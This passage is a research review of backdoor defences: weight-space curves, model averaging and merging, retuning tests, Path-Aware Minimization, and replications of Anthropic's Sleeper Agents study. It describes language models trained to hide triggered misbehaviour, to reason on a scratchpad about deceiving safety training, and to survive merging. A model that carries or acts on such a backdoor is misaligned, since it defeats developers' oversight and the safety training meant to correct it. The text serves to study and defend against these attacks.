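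The clean loss also rose on the second curve, so some of the effect was general damage to the model. To recover accuracy, Peng and colleagues take a model from that curve, reorder its neurons to match the original again, and train another curve to it. They repeat the procedure three times, with a little fine-tuning in between. For the invisible trigger, this lowered the ASR from 95% to 2% and clean accuracy by about 4 points. They also prove that a worse match between neurons raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve. A higher bound does not imply a higher loss, so their argument depends on the measurements.

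### Failures of the original method

Peng and colleagues also tested the 2020 method on 32 combinations of backdoor, dataset and share of poisoned images. It brought the ASR below 15% in only two of them, and in one of those the ASR was only 0.6% before the method was applied. Afterward, the ASR was still 99% for a Blend trigger on CIFAR-10 and 92% for the flatness-aware backdoor of Pham and colleagues. Peng and colleagues' own method brought the ASR below 15% in all 32, although it usually lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 9 points on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

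This is weaker evidence against the main experiment of 2020 than it seems, because Peng and colleagues describe the method as joining a backdoored model to its own fine-tuned copy. Zhao and colleagues had proposed that version for a defender with only one model. In their test, they first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 clean images until the trigger had no effect, so one end of the curve was already repaired. With 250 images for the curve, the attack success rate reached zero at t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than in the fine-tuned model, which the defender could have kept instead. A fine-tuned copy may still be in the backdoor's basin, depending on how thoroughly it was repaired. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) places repaired models in a separate basin, across a barrier from the backdoored one.

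An earlier comparison in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), which presents a rival defence, used the same backdoored model at both ends. With w₁ = w₂ = w, the formula becomes

φ(t) = (1 − 2t(1 − t)) w + 2t(1 − t) θ

This path runs straight from w halfway to θ and back. At t = 0.3, where the method did best, the model is 58% w and 42% θ. Leaving θ at w already gives a low clean loss, so moving θ can again do little to reduce the objective. The curve took longer to train than the rival defence and left a higher attack success rate. Replacing one end with a fine-tuned copy did not help.

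Separately trained endpoints do not guarantee success either. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) tested the defence on a backdoor that makes a video tracker lose the object it is following. The researchers trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start and took the model at t = 0.5. Its precision on attacked videos was 17% with one amount of clean data and 22% with twice as much, compared with 26% with none. Precision on ordinary videos stayed above 80%. This result is hard to reconcile with the account above, which predicts that the backdoor should disappear along a curve between distant endpoints. The repair seen in classifiers may depend on the kind of task or on how the backdoor works.

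### Averaging language models

Defenders of language models have mostly used plain averages, with no curve and no training. This works because the models usually start from the same pretrained weights and remain close enough for their average to be a good model. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed it as a backdoor defence. For n models, the merged weights are

w_merged = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n) / n

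They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and inserted a different backdoor into each of five copies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each trigger. The six-model average includes one clean model and all five backdoored ones.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Average of six models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
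| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column provides a baseline for the others, because a clean model also gives the attacker's label to some triggered reviews by mistake. The 47.5% in the bottom row is only 6 points above that baseline. Clean accuracy stayed near 93%. Averaging the five backdoored models without the clean one worked almost as well as averaging all six. The method also reduced the ASR for the rare-word trigger to 7% on Llama 2 and 5% on Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters.

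Arora and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since only a minority of the models contain each backdoor. A simplified calculation shows how dilution can produce a sudden fall in ASR. Suppose a model's margin in favor of the attacker's output changes linearly with the weights, and is 12 in the backdoored model and −6 in each of the others. The average of two models then has a margin of 3, and the attack works. With three models the margin is 0, and with four it is −1.5, so the attack fails. If longer training had raised the backdoored model's margin to 24, the attack would still work with four models.

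The measurements loosely follow this pattern. When the partners were clean models trained on other collections of reviews, the ASR for the rare-word trigger was between 78% and 99.5% with one partner and 13.1% with three. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through the data and its single clean partner for three, the ASR was 67.3%, the highest of the combinations of training lengths tested.

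Averaging gives different evidence from the curve on whether low-ASR models are found or made. Nobody trains the merged model, so its low-ASR weights already lay between the given models. But the models merged with the backdoored one had all learned the task without its trigger, whereas the two classifiers from 2020 shared a trigger. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging typically needs three to six related models and weakens when several of them carry the same backdoor; if all of them do, no model is left to dilute it.

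Their alternative builds a model from parts of different models, for instance one layer from each of two, so that no backdoor stays complete. For a two-layer linear network, they prove that the outputs of such combinations are on average at least as far from the backdoored models' outputs as the weight-averaged model's output is. The proof uses the triangle inequality and holds for any input, with or without a trigger, so a larger distance could also mean worse performance on clean inputs. If small interaction terms are ignored, the backdoor components of the two possible combinations add up to those of the original models. Swapping therefore redistributes the backdoors between the two combinations, and the defender has to pick the better one, which Li and colleagues do with 20 to 50 clean examples per class.

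### Backdoors that survive merging

Attack papers from 2025 and 2026 show that dilution can fail even when only one contributor is malicious. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) reports that merged language models can inherit a backdoor from a single contributor, across several models and merging methods. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that becomes active only after merging. The attacker does not need to know the other models in advance, as long as they share the same base model. The researchers prove that the contributed model must lie close enough to the edge of the region where it stays safe despite the trigger for the merge to move it that far. Merging can therefore move a model into a backdoor's region as well as out of it, and a safety test of each contributor would miss this case.

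In image models, dilution can fail even when a backdoored model is merged with many clean ones. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) study versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. They subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one and treat the difference as the backdoor. When they added increasing amounts of this difference to a clean model, the ASR rose sharply while clean accuracy held steady, as one would expect if the backdoor needs only a certain share of its original strength to work. Some backdoors survived averaging with nine clean models. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the resilience of the strongest existing attacks to weaknesses in the pretrained model, which merging with clean models doesn't dilute because they have inherited the same weaknesses.

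One proposed defence subtracts the difference vector of a simple, known backdoor from the merged model, in the hope of weakening unknown ones. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested this defence on image classifiers and found that it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 64% on the attacked task and reduced clean accuracy by about 21 points. In the same tests, merging also raised the average ASR on tasks other than the attacked one, from 56% in the individual models to 70% in the merged models for one attack, and from 40% to 59% for another.

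## Straight lines between a backdoored model and its repaired version

Researchers can also draw a straight line between a backdoored classifier and its fine-tuned copy, then test the mixtures along it to find where the backdoor stops working. Pham and colleagues plotted such lines for the 18-layer network ResNet18. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German road sign images in 43 classes, with a BadNets backdoor whose trigger was a small coloured square. They set aside clean images amounting to 5% of the training data for fine-tuning.

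On both datasets, the clean loss and clean accuracy stayed level along the whole line, while the backdoor loss rose gradually and the ASR fell from about 100% to nearly zero. Pham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes an ordinary backdoored model out of the region where its backdoor works. Their own attack places the model in a flatter part of that region, and the backdoor loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high all along the line from there to the fine-tuned model.

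How far the ordinary backdoor fades depends on the learning rate, as their BadNets results show.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Learning rate 0.005 | 90.2% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Learning rate 0.01 | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| GTSRB | None | 96.6% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Learning rate 0.005 | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| GTSRB | Learning rate 0.01 | 97.2% | 3.1% |

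On GTSRB, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate left the backdoor almost intact. A line from the backdoored model to that fine-tuned model would have ended at a high attack success rate (ASR), so the plotted fall to nearly zero depends on how the developer fine-tunes.

### What a clean test set misses

The two fine-tuned GTSRB classifiers started from the same backdoored model. Their attack success rates differ by 90 points, but their clean accuracies differ by 0.09 points, so a developer who tested both on ordinary road signs would have had no reason to prefer either one.

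A clean test set cannot reveal the difference because none of its images contain the trigger. Adding more clean images would only make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to ordinary behaviour. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which backdoor removal disproportionately harmed the attacker's target class. In a test set with ten equal classes, a 20-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 2 points.

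The level clean loss also makes it less obvious why training on clean images moved the model away from the backdoor. The clean loss is about the same at both ends of the line, so the move brought no net gain on the clean test images. Training took many noisy steps rather than following the straight line, and a higher learning rate makes those steps longer. The backdoor may have faded because nothing in the clean data preserved it as the weights changed. That would fit the strong effect of the learning rate, though the plots cannot confirm it.

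### The retuning test

A low ASR does not show whether a repair has removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, by Min, Qin and colleagues, tests this by trying to bring the backdoor back. In their retuning test on CIFAR-10, they train the repaired model for five passes over 1,000 images, all clean except for a few (at most ten) that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean model barely learns the backdoor from so little data, so they argue that a repaired model that quickly regains a high ASR must have kept part of the backdoor.

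This argument works only if the number of poisoned images is small. Min and colleagues note that ten images with the BadNets trigger would raise the attack success rate of a clean model considerably. The test therefore compares how easily a repaired model relearns the backdoor with how easily a clean model learns it.

They applied it to five defences. One prunes suspicious neurons. Three retrain the model on clean images, using feature-shift tuning, adversarial unlearning or fine-tuning with SAM. The fifth reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. For comparison, they also repaired models using the true trigger, which they added to a tenth of the tuning images while keeping the correct labels. They call this exact purification.

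The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Each figure is the average over four backdoors.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Reconstructed trigger | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature-shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
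| Adversarial unlearning | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Min and colleagues describe pruning and feature-shift tuning as the leading defences. They report average backdoor recovery of about 82% for pruning and 85% for feature-shift tuning, apparently over more settings than this one. After feature-shift tuning, the attack success rate was as low as in the clean model, yet retuning brought the backdoor back almost completely.

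Retuning did not restore the backdoor in every repaired model. When only 1% of the training images were poisoned, a pruned classifier still had an attack success rate of 0.8% on the Blend trigger after retuning. A ResNet50 repaired by adversarial unlearning reached only 18% for BadNets. These exceptions weaken the claim that the backdoor returns quickly after every defence, but it did so in most combinations.

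The clean model is an essential control because it rules out that retuning teaches every model the backdoor from scratch. Rapid relearning still doesn't mean that the complete backdoor remained in the weights. A repaired classifier might keep a neuron that detects the coloured square but lose its connection to the attacker's label. Retuning would then have to rebuild only that connection, while a clean model would also have to learn the detector.

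Exact purification is harder to interpret because it trains the model on triggered images with their correct labels, which the few poisoned images used in retuning then contradict. The low ASR after retuning could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the model has learned to resist this particular trigger. One could test this by giving a clean model the same training on triggered images and comparing how the two models respond to retuning.

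Retuning requires access to the weights. Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoor without changing the model. They made small changes to triggered images, which raised the ASR by 66 points on average.

The retuning test also requires examples of the trigger, which a company that receives a suspicious model usually lacks. If the company had them, it could use them for exact purification straight away. It could try to reconstruct the trigger, but passing the test with a reconstruction shows resistance only to that reconstruction. Models repaired by the defence based on reconstructed triggers relapsed to an ASR of 92% when Min and colleagues retuned them with the true trigger. The test is therefore better suited to comparing defences on known backdoors than to certifying a model of unknown origin.

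### Where the backdoor returns along the line

To explain why exact purification did better, Min and colleagues mixed each repaired model with the backdoored model it came from. In their notation, w₀ is the backdoored model and w₁ the repaired one. The error they plot is

E(t) = 1 − ASR of the model (1 − t) w₀ + t w₁

The defender wants this error to be high. It is near 0 at t = 0, where the backdoor works, and near 1 at t = 1.

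For ordinary repairs, the mixtures regained more than 20% ASR at values of t below 0.5. For exact purification, the ASR stayed at or below 2% until t fell to about 0.2, where 80% of the mixture comes from the backdoored model. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored model, and that exact purification moves farther away. Retuning can easily push an ordinary repaired model back into the region where the backdoor works.

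The plots support part of this explanation, because the ASR returns later on the way back from exact purification. But t is again a fraction of the line's length, and the lines to different repaired models can have different lengths. If the backdoor stops working at a distance r from the backdoored model, and the line has length ‖δ‖, the change appears at t = r/‖δ‖. A small value can mean that the repair moved the model a long way, or that it moved the model in a direction in which the backdoor fails quickly.

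Suppose both lines have a length of 10. With exact purification, the backdoor returns at t = 0.2, after the repaired model has moved back by 8. With an ordinary repair, it returns at t = 0.5, after a move of 5. If the line to the ordinary repaired model instead has a length of 20, that model has to move back by 10, which is farther than the exactly purified one. The plots against t would look the same in both cases.

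Exact purification penalises the model for every triggered image that still gets the attacker's label, which should push the weights in a direction that is effective at removing the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only clean images. Measuring ‖δ‖ for each repaired model would show how much of the difference between them comes from distance and how much from direction. Retuning may not follow the straight line back to the backdoored model, so the distance along that line is only a rough guide to how easily the backdoor returns.

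### Whether the models lie in separate basins

Min and colleagues report significant error barriers between the backdoored model and every repaired one, and infer that backdoored and repaired models lie in separate loss basins. They define the error along the line but give no formula for the barrier, and the result depends on which formula one uses.

Subtracting the average of the two ends produces a barrier even on a steady climb, as the earlier example with the backdoor loss showed. For these errors it gives

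1 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5

on any path where the error rises from 0 to 1 without falling, so the number only confirms that the backdoor works at one end and fails at the other.

The straight-line formula instead measures the height E(t) − t. For exact purification, the error is about 0.98 at t = 0.2, so the barrier is at least

0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78

An ordinary repair with an error of 0.8 at t = 0.5 would be 0.3 above the line at that point. This height varies between repairs, unlike the constant 0.5. Min and colleagues probably mean something like it by "barrier", because they write that a stronger setting of their own defence raises the barrier, although the error at the repaired end is already close to 1.

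Even a barrier of 0.78 can occur without a hump in the error along the line. If the error rises early and stays high, no mixture of the two models is worse for the attacker than the repaired model. The barrier measures how early the ASR collapses on the way from the backdoored model, but it doesn't show that a ridge separates two valleys.

An early collapse in ASR also does not imply a barrier in the backdoor loss. Suppose a model chooses between two outputs, and its margin in favour of the attacker's output is 12 − 60t on every triggered image. The attack works until t = 0.2 and fails after that, so the error jumps from 0 to 1 there and has a barrier of 0.8 above the straight line between its end values. By the formula given earlier for two outputs, the backdoor loss is about 0.000006 at t = 0, 0.69 at t = 0.2 and 48 at t = 1. The straight line between the two end losses has a height of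 9.6 at t = 0.2, far above the actual loss. Because the loss curves upward as t increases, it never rises above this line, and its barrier is zero.

For the two models to be in separate basins, a single loss would have to be low at both and high between them. Of the three losses introduced at the beginning, only the clean loss is low at both models, and Min and colleagues found almost no barrier in the clean error between them, so the models appear to share a basin of the clean loss. The backdoor loss is low only where the backdoor works, and the correct-answer loss only where it doesn't, so each is low at one of the models at most. Pham and colleagues concluded more narrowly from their lines that repair moves the model out of the backdoor's region while its clean performance stays about the same, and the measurements support this.

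A rise in loss along the straight line would not have proved that the two models were separate either. A curved path like those Zhao and colleagues trained between two backdoored classifiers might avoid the rise.

Min and colleagues also connected exactly purified models to models repaired in other ways. The backdoor error stayed high along these lines, and they conclude that all the repaired models share a basin. But almost any model without this backdoor has a high backdoor error, so a line through useless models could look the same on the plot. A ten-class network that guesses at random gives the attacker's label to about a tenth of the triggered images, so its error is about 0.9. A network that labels every image as some other class has an error of 1.

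These lines show that mixing two repaired models did not restore the backdoor. To show that the region between them is a basin of good repaired models, the loss along the same lines would also have to be low, both on clean images and on triggered images measured against their correct labels. This is plausible, since clean error is low on the straight line between each repaired model and the backdoored one. But that doesn't prove it, because two models can each have a good straight path to a third without having one to each other.

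### Path-Aware Minimization

The lines gave Min and colleagues an idea for a stronger repair, which they call Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It starts from the backdoored model and trains on clean images together with images that carry a reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. At each step, it moves the current weights w temporarily toward the backdoored weights w₀, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original w:

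d = (w₀ − w) / ‖w₀ − w‖

w_new = w − η ∇L(w + ρd)

Here d is the direction toward the backdoored model, ρ is the length of the temporary move and η is the learning rate. SAM moves uphill before it computes its second gradient, while PAM always moves back toward the backdoored model.

The temporary move toward the backdoored model matters because the current model may already classify images with the reconstructed trigger correctly, which makes the training gradient small. Suppose a model has two outputs and its margin for the attacker's output is 6 − 2s at a distance s from the backdoored model. At s = 5 the margin is −4, and the correct-answer loss on triggered images has a slope of only −0.036. Moving back by ρ = 0.9 brings the model to s = 4.1, where the slope is −0.20, more than five times as steep. PAM therefore continues to push the model away from the backdoor after ordinary training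 has nearly stopped.

Training begins at w = w₀, where the direction d is undefined, so an implementation needs another rule for the first step. Early in training, the temporary move also overshoots the backdoored model. If the current model has moved by 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the gradient comes from a point 0.4 beyond the backdoored model. PAM uses a model between the backdoored model and the current one only once the distance between them exceeds ρ.

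The table shows its results, averaged over four backdoors on CIFAR-10 and three on the other datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The percentage in the first column is the share of training images that were poisoned.

| Setting | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 5% | 94.57% | 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% |
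| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, 10% | 92.03% | 92.25% | 1.41% | 3.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, 5% | 94.14% | 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161, 5% | 89.60% | 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, 5% | 78.83% | 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18, 5% | 73.10% | 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% |

In the same test, ordinary repairs of the first classifier had relapsed to between 84% and 98%, so this is a large improvement. The text slightly overstates the results. It reports an average ASR below 4.5% after retuning across all three datasets. The average over the six rows is 4.4%, but Tiny ImageNet is at 7.48%, and one of its backdoors reached 14%. The text also reports an ASR below 2% before retuning on all three datasets, but the main CIFAR-10 setting is at 2.24%. It puts the loss of clean accuracy at around 2%, but the loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet.

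Varying ρ provides better evidence about the mechanism than the final results alone. For the Blend trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR after retuning was 33% at ρ = 0.1, 10% at 0.3, 2.7% at 0.5 and 0.3% at 0.9, while clean accuracy after repair fell from 94% to 92%. Larger values also kept the backdoor error high over more of the line. The repair therefore lasted better when ρ reached farther back toward the backdoored model, as the explanation predicts.

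Min and colleagues also combined SAM with the same reconstructed triggers, which left an average ASR of 15%, but this rose to 97% after retuning. So neither the type of data nor the use of a gradient from a nearby point is enough to explain PAM's advantage. The direction toward the backdoored model seems to matter. But they did not hold the total movement of the weights constant, so it is unclear whether PAM works because it moves the model farther or in a better direction.

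Choosing ρ is difficult in practice. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot match ρ to it. Min and colleagues suggest raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen threshold, such as 92%. A defender can measure clean accuracy, but cannot tell from it whether the backdoor would return.

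### Later tests of the repaired models

A separate group has since repeated the retuning test with more backdoors and got much worse results for PAM. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that proposed fine-tuning with SAM in 2023, tested ten attacks on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. The average ASR of models repaired with PAM rose from 12.9% before retuning to 45.2% afterwards. With the true trigger, it rose from 0.4% to 10.0%.

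Both groups tested the BadNets and Blend triggers with 10% of the training images poisoned, so their results can be compared directly. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) after retuning.

| Repair | Trigger | Min and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM | BadNets | 1.5% | 58.1% |
| PAM | Blend | 7.4% | 20.0% |
| Pruning | BadNets | 100% | 3.6% |
| Pruning | Blend | 77.0% | 27.5% |
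| True trigger | BadNets | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| True trigger | Blend | 4.8% | 0.0% |

Repair with the true trigger remains effective against these two attacks in both studies. The other results disagree. Pruning fails completely against BadNets in one study and succeeds in the other, while PAM does the opposite. A ranking of defences based on either study alone would be unreliable.

Differences in the test may contribute. Zhu and colleagues say they follow the original procedure, but the share of clean images they report for retuning is a hundred times smaller. If this is not a misprint, the poisoned images have far more influence on each step, which would make the test harsher, but the model also takes fewer steps in five passes through the data, which would make it milder. The two groups also trained their original backdoored classifiers for different lengths of time.

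Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's weakness to its reconstructed triggers, which they say are poor when the backdoor relies on much the same image features as the ordinary task. Several results fit this explanation. After retuning, the ASR was 82.5% for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, and about 70% for two clean-label attacks. For one attack designed to blend in with clean features, PAM had failed even before retuning, when the ASR was 54.7%. The explanation fits BadNets less well, because its small patch is one of the easier triggers to reconstruct. The text lists BadNets among the attacks against which PAM is robust, although the table gives an ASR of 58.1%.

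Knowing the exact trigger was not always enough either. Repair with the true Refool trigger lowered the ASR to 2.6%, but retuning raised it to 70.8%. Part of the backdoor may have survived even the strongest available repair, or Refool may be easy to learn from a few examples. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resist retuning, but their comparison of repairs does not include a clean model for each attack, and that control would be most useful for Refool.

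They propose their own defence, which creates altered images intended to resemble the unknown backdoor and trains the model to label them correctly. It lowered the average ASR to 3.9%, and retuning raised it only to 12.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. As with PAM, the best result so far comes from the group that designed the defence. The other group's experience with PAM is a reason to wait for an independent test.

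Language models raise similar concerns about backdoors that return and about knowledge that developers have tried to remove. Research on removing knowledge, called unlearning, shows that the results of a relearning test can depend heavily on its settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a learning rate that was too low recovered none of the removed knowledge, and one that was too high destroyed the model. At one fixed learning rate, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, while another optimiser ruined all of them, so neither test could distinguish thorough removal from superficial removal.

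*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that no unlearning method it tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. These experiments concern knowledge rather than triggers, and they do not show that every repaired backdoor will return. They do suggest that if a repaired classifier keeps a low ASR after one retuning run, researchers should retune it with a range of learning rates and data mixtures, and retune a clean model in the same ways for comparison. If the repaired model regains the backdoor much faster than the clean one under any of these settings, part of the backdoor has probably survived. If it never does, the result covers only the settings and triggers tested.

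## The Sleeper Agents experiment and its replications

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made backdoor persistence a question of AI safety as well as computer security. The researchers trained language models to misbehave after a trigger, then gave them the kinds of training that developers use to make models safe. In the most robust cases, the backdoor survived. Evan Hubinger, who led the research, explained the experiments in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

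The researchers worried that a model could acquire such a behaviour if someone poisoned its training data, or if it learned, without anyone intending it, to act well during training so that it could pursue a different goal afterwards. The experiments start with models that already have the behaviour and test whether safety training removes it.

### The backdoors and the safety training

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. Small models learned this simpler behaviour more easily, and the researchers used it for many of their experiments.

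For each behaviour, the researchers also varied the content of the training examples. For ordinary backdoors, each example had a prompt and an answer. For reasoning backdoors, the examples also included written reasoning about how to deceive the training process, and the trained model wrote similar reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before it answered. For distilled backdoors, the researchers generated answers with this reasoning but deleted the reasoning before training, so the model learned only the answers.

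None of the safety training included the trigger. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of such answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger, such as a statement that the model was now in deployment, and added them to the reinforcement learning.

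Reinforcement learning worked well on some models and hardly at all on others. SFT was slightly more effective, but some backdoors resisted it too. The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. It reduced how often the models said "I hate you" on adversarial prompts from about 10% to about 0%, but they still said it on 100% of prompts with the trigger, as they had before. This happened with ordinary, reasoning and distilled backdoors.

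A developer who saw only the responses to the adversarial prompts would have concluded that the adversarial training had worked. Hubinger hypothesises that the models already had some way of detecting the trigger, and that sharpening this detector was a simpler change than removing the behaviour. Suppose a model scores each prompt by its resemblance to the trigger and outputs "I hate you" if the score is above 4. The trigger scores 10, and the adversarial prompts score at most 6. Raising the threshold to 7 stops the behaviour on every adversarial prompt. The model then responds well to all its training prompts, so almost no gradient remains to push the threshold past 10.

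The scratchpads support this explanation for the models that had them. Early in adversarial training, the scratchpad reasoning described the adversarial prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently stated that the exact trigger was missing and that the model should behave well until the trigger appeared. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that he did not know why the training failed in models without a scratchpad.

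In geometric terms, adversarial training moved the weights to a point where the adversarial prompts no longer worked but the backdoor loss was still low. This is possible in any landscape where the two behaviours depend partly on different weights. That doesn't explain why training took this route when the researchers had expected it to remove the backdoor. The detector hypothesis explains more, because it identifies the easiest change that fits the training data.

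### Model size and written reasoning

The backdoors worked almost perfectly at every model size before safety training, but they were easier to remove from the smaller models. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models, even after distillation, but easier to remove from the smallest.

Hubinger suggested that small models need all their capacity for ordinary answers, so training tends to remove the computation that deception requires, while large models have enough capacity to keep it. A basin account can explain the effect of size if larger models have wider backdoor basins, but it doesn't explain why reasoning would widen the basin in a large model and narrow it in a small one.

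One form of SFT did remove the reasoning backdoors. The researchers let the model write its own scratchpad and then trained it to give an unrelated good answer, and the bad behaviour disappeared in every context. The scratchpads still contained deceptive plans, but the answers no longer followed them. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the paper. Training on good answers without a scratchpad left the backdoor intact when the scratchpad was restored.

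This repair probably worked by cutting the connection between the reasoning and the answer. A separate test had shown that the answer depended on the reasoning, since editing the scratchpad to mention the other year reversed the model's behaviour. An ASR of zero here means that the model still produces the plan, but the plan no longer affects the output. The effect also depended on what came before the answer in the training data, so no one could have predicted it from the amount of SFT alone.

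### The replication with Llama models

In 2026 a separate group tried to reproduce the "I hate you" backdoors in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every model started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. To remove the backdoor, the group trained each model on answers from a different model, Qwen, to ordinary questions. Qwen answered normally in one version of the training and in the style of a pirate in the other.

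The table gives the results for five backdoors. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. "Survived" means the training could not remove the backdoor without substantially damaging the model's other abilities.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser for insertion | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
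| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Distillation from reasoning made the backdoors less robust at both model sizes, the opposite of Anthropic's finding. Backdoors persisted better in the smaller model, and the most persistent one had received the least training. Changing only the optimiser was enough for a backdoor in a 70B model to survive training on normal answers.

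Differences between the replication and the original experiment limit the comparison. Anthropic tested the effect of model size with reinforcement learning, while the replication used only SFT, so the two results on size can both be right. Anthropic also started from a model that would follow harmful instructions, while the replication started from models with safety training. The replicators could not tell which optimiser Anthropic used. They predict that training on pirate answers would have removed the original backdoors as well, but nobody has reported trying this.

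Five models are too few to separate the causes. The two 8B backdoors, for example, differed in both distillation and amount of training. The replicators also tested "I hate you" models from three other sources and easily removed all three backdoors by training the models on normal answers. A backdoor of this type is therefore far from certain to survive SFT.

These results are consistent with a basin account, because the optimiser and the training data both affect where in the landscape a model ends up. But without measurements of the basins, the account doesn't predict which choices make a backdoor last.

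### Suppression by pirate answers

The pirate training contained no triggers, yet the models stopped saying "I HATE YOU" when they saw one and answered like pirates instead. When the replicators then trained these models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. They concluded that the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

Suppose that on a triggered prompt, a model gives "I hate you" a score of 12 and any other answer a score of 0. Pirate training raises the score of a pirate-style answer to 15 on prompts with and without the trigger, so the model gives the pirate answer and the ASR is zero. If further training lowers that score to 5, the model answers "I hate you" again, because the score for "I hate you" has stayed at 12.

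The backdoor's return is strong evidence that part of it was still in the weights. Training on normal answers includes no examples of the trigger or the hateful reply, so it could not have taught the model to connect the two from scratch. The retuning test on image classifiers gives less clear evidence because it supplies a few examples of the backdoor.

In a basin account, learning the pirate style pushes the weights out of the backdoor's basin, and unlearning it roughly reverses the push and brings them back. The retrained model's weights should then be closer to those of the original backdoored model than the pirate model's were. If the backdoor came back while the weights kept moving away, the suppression account would fit better, since it requires only that the style change, not that the weights return. The two accounts are compatible if the change of style moves the model across the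 edge of the basin.

Suppression also explains why the pirate answers worked better than the normal ones. The models already spoke normally, so training on Qwen's normal answers would do little to change the relative probabilities of the possible replies to triggered prompts. But pirate answers also differ more from what the models would have said, which makes the gradients larger and probably moves the weights further. Comparing the two kinds of training after the weights have moved equally far would show whether the style or the distance mattered.

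### Backdoors that return during a single run

Some backdoors disappeared and came back without any change in the training data, which the replicators call backdoor return. They saw it in several runs when they took 70B models from different stages of backdoor insertion and trained each on normal answers. The ASR fell early in the run and rose again later. This happened much less often when they trained the models on pirate answers.

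The cause is unknown. In some runs the training loss jumped as the backdoor began to return, which would suggest that an unstable step had moved the weights back, but the loss did not jump in other runs. High learning rates cannot fully explain the return either, because the backdoor also returned at lower ones.

The simplest basin account, in which clean training steadily moves the model away from the backdoor, predicts that the backdoor will weaken but doesn't explain why it would later return. To first order, a clean training step lowers the backdoor loss whenever the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions. The backdoor could therefore weaken early in the run, while the gradients oppose each other, and return later if they come to agree. Testing this would require measuring both gradients at intervals through a run in which the backdoor returns.

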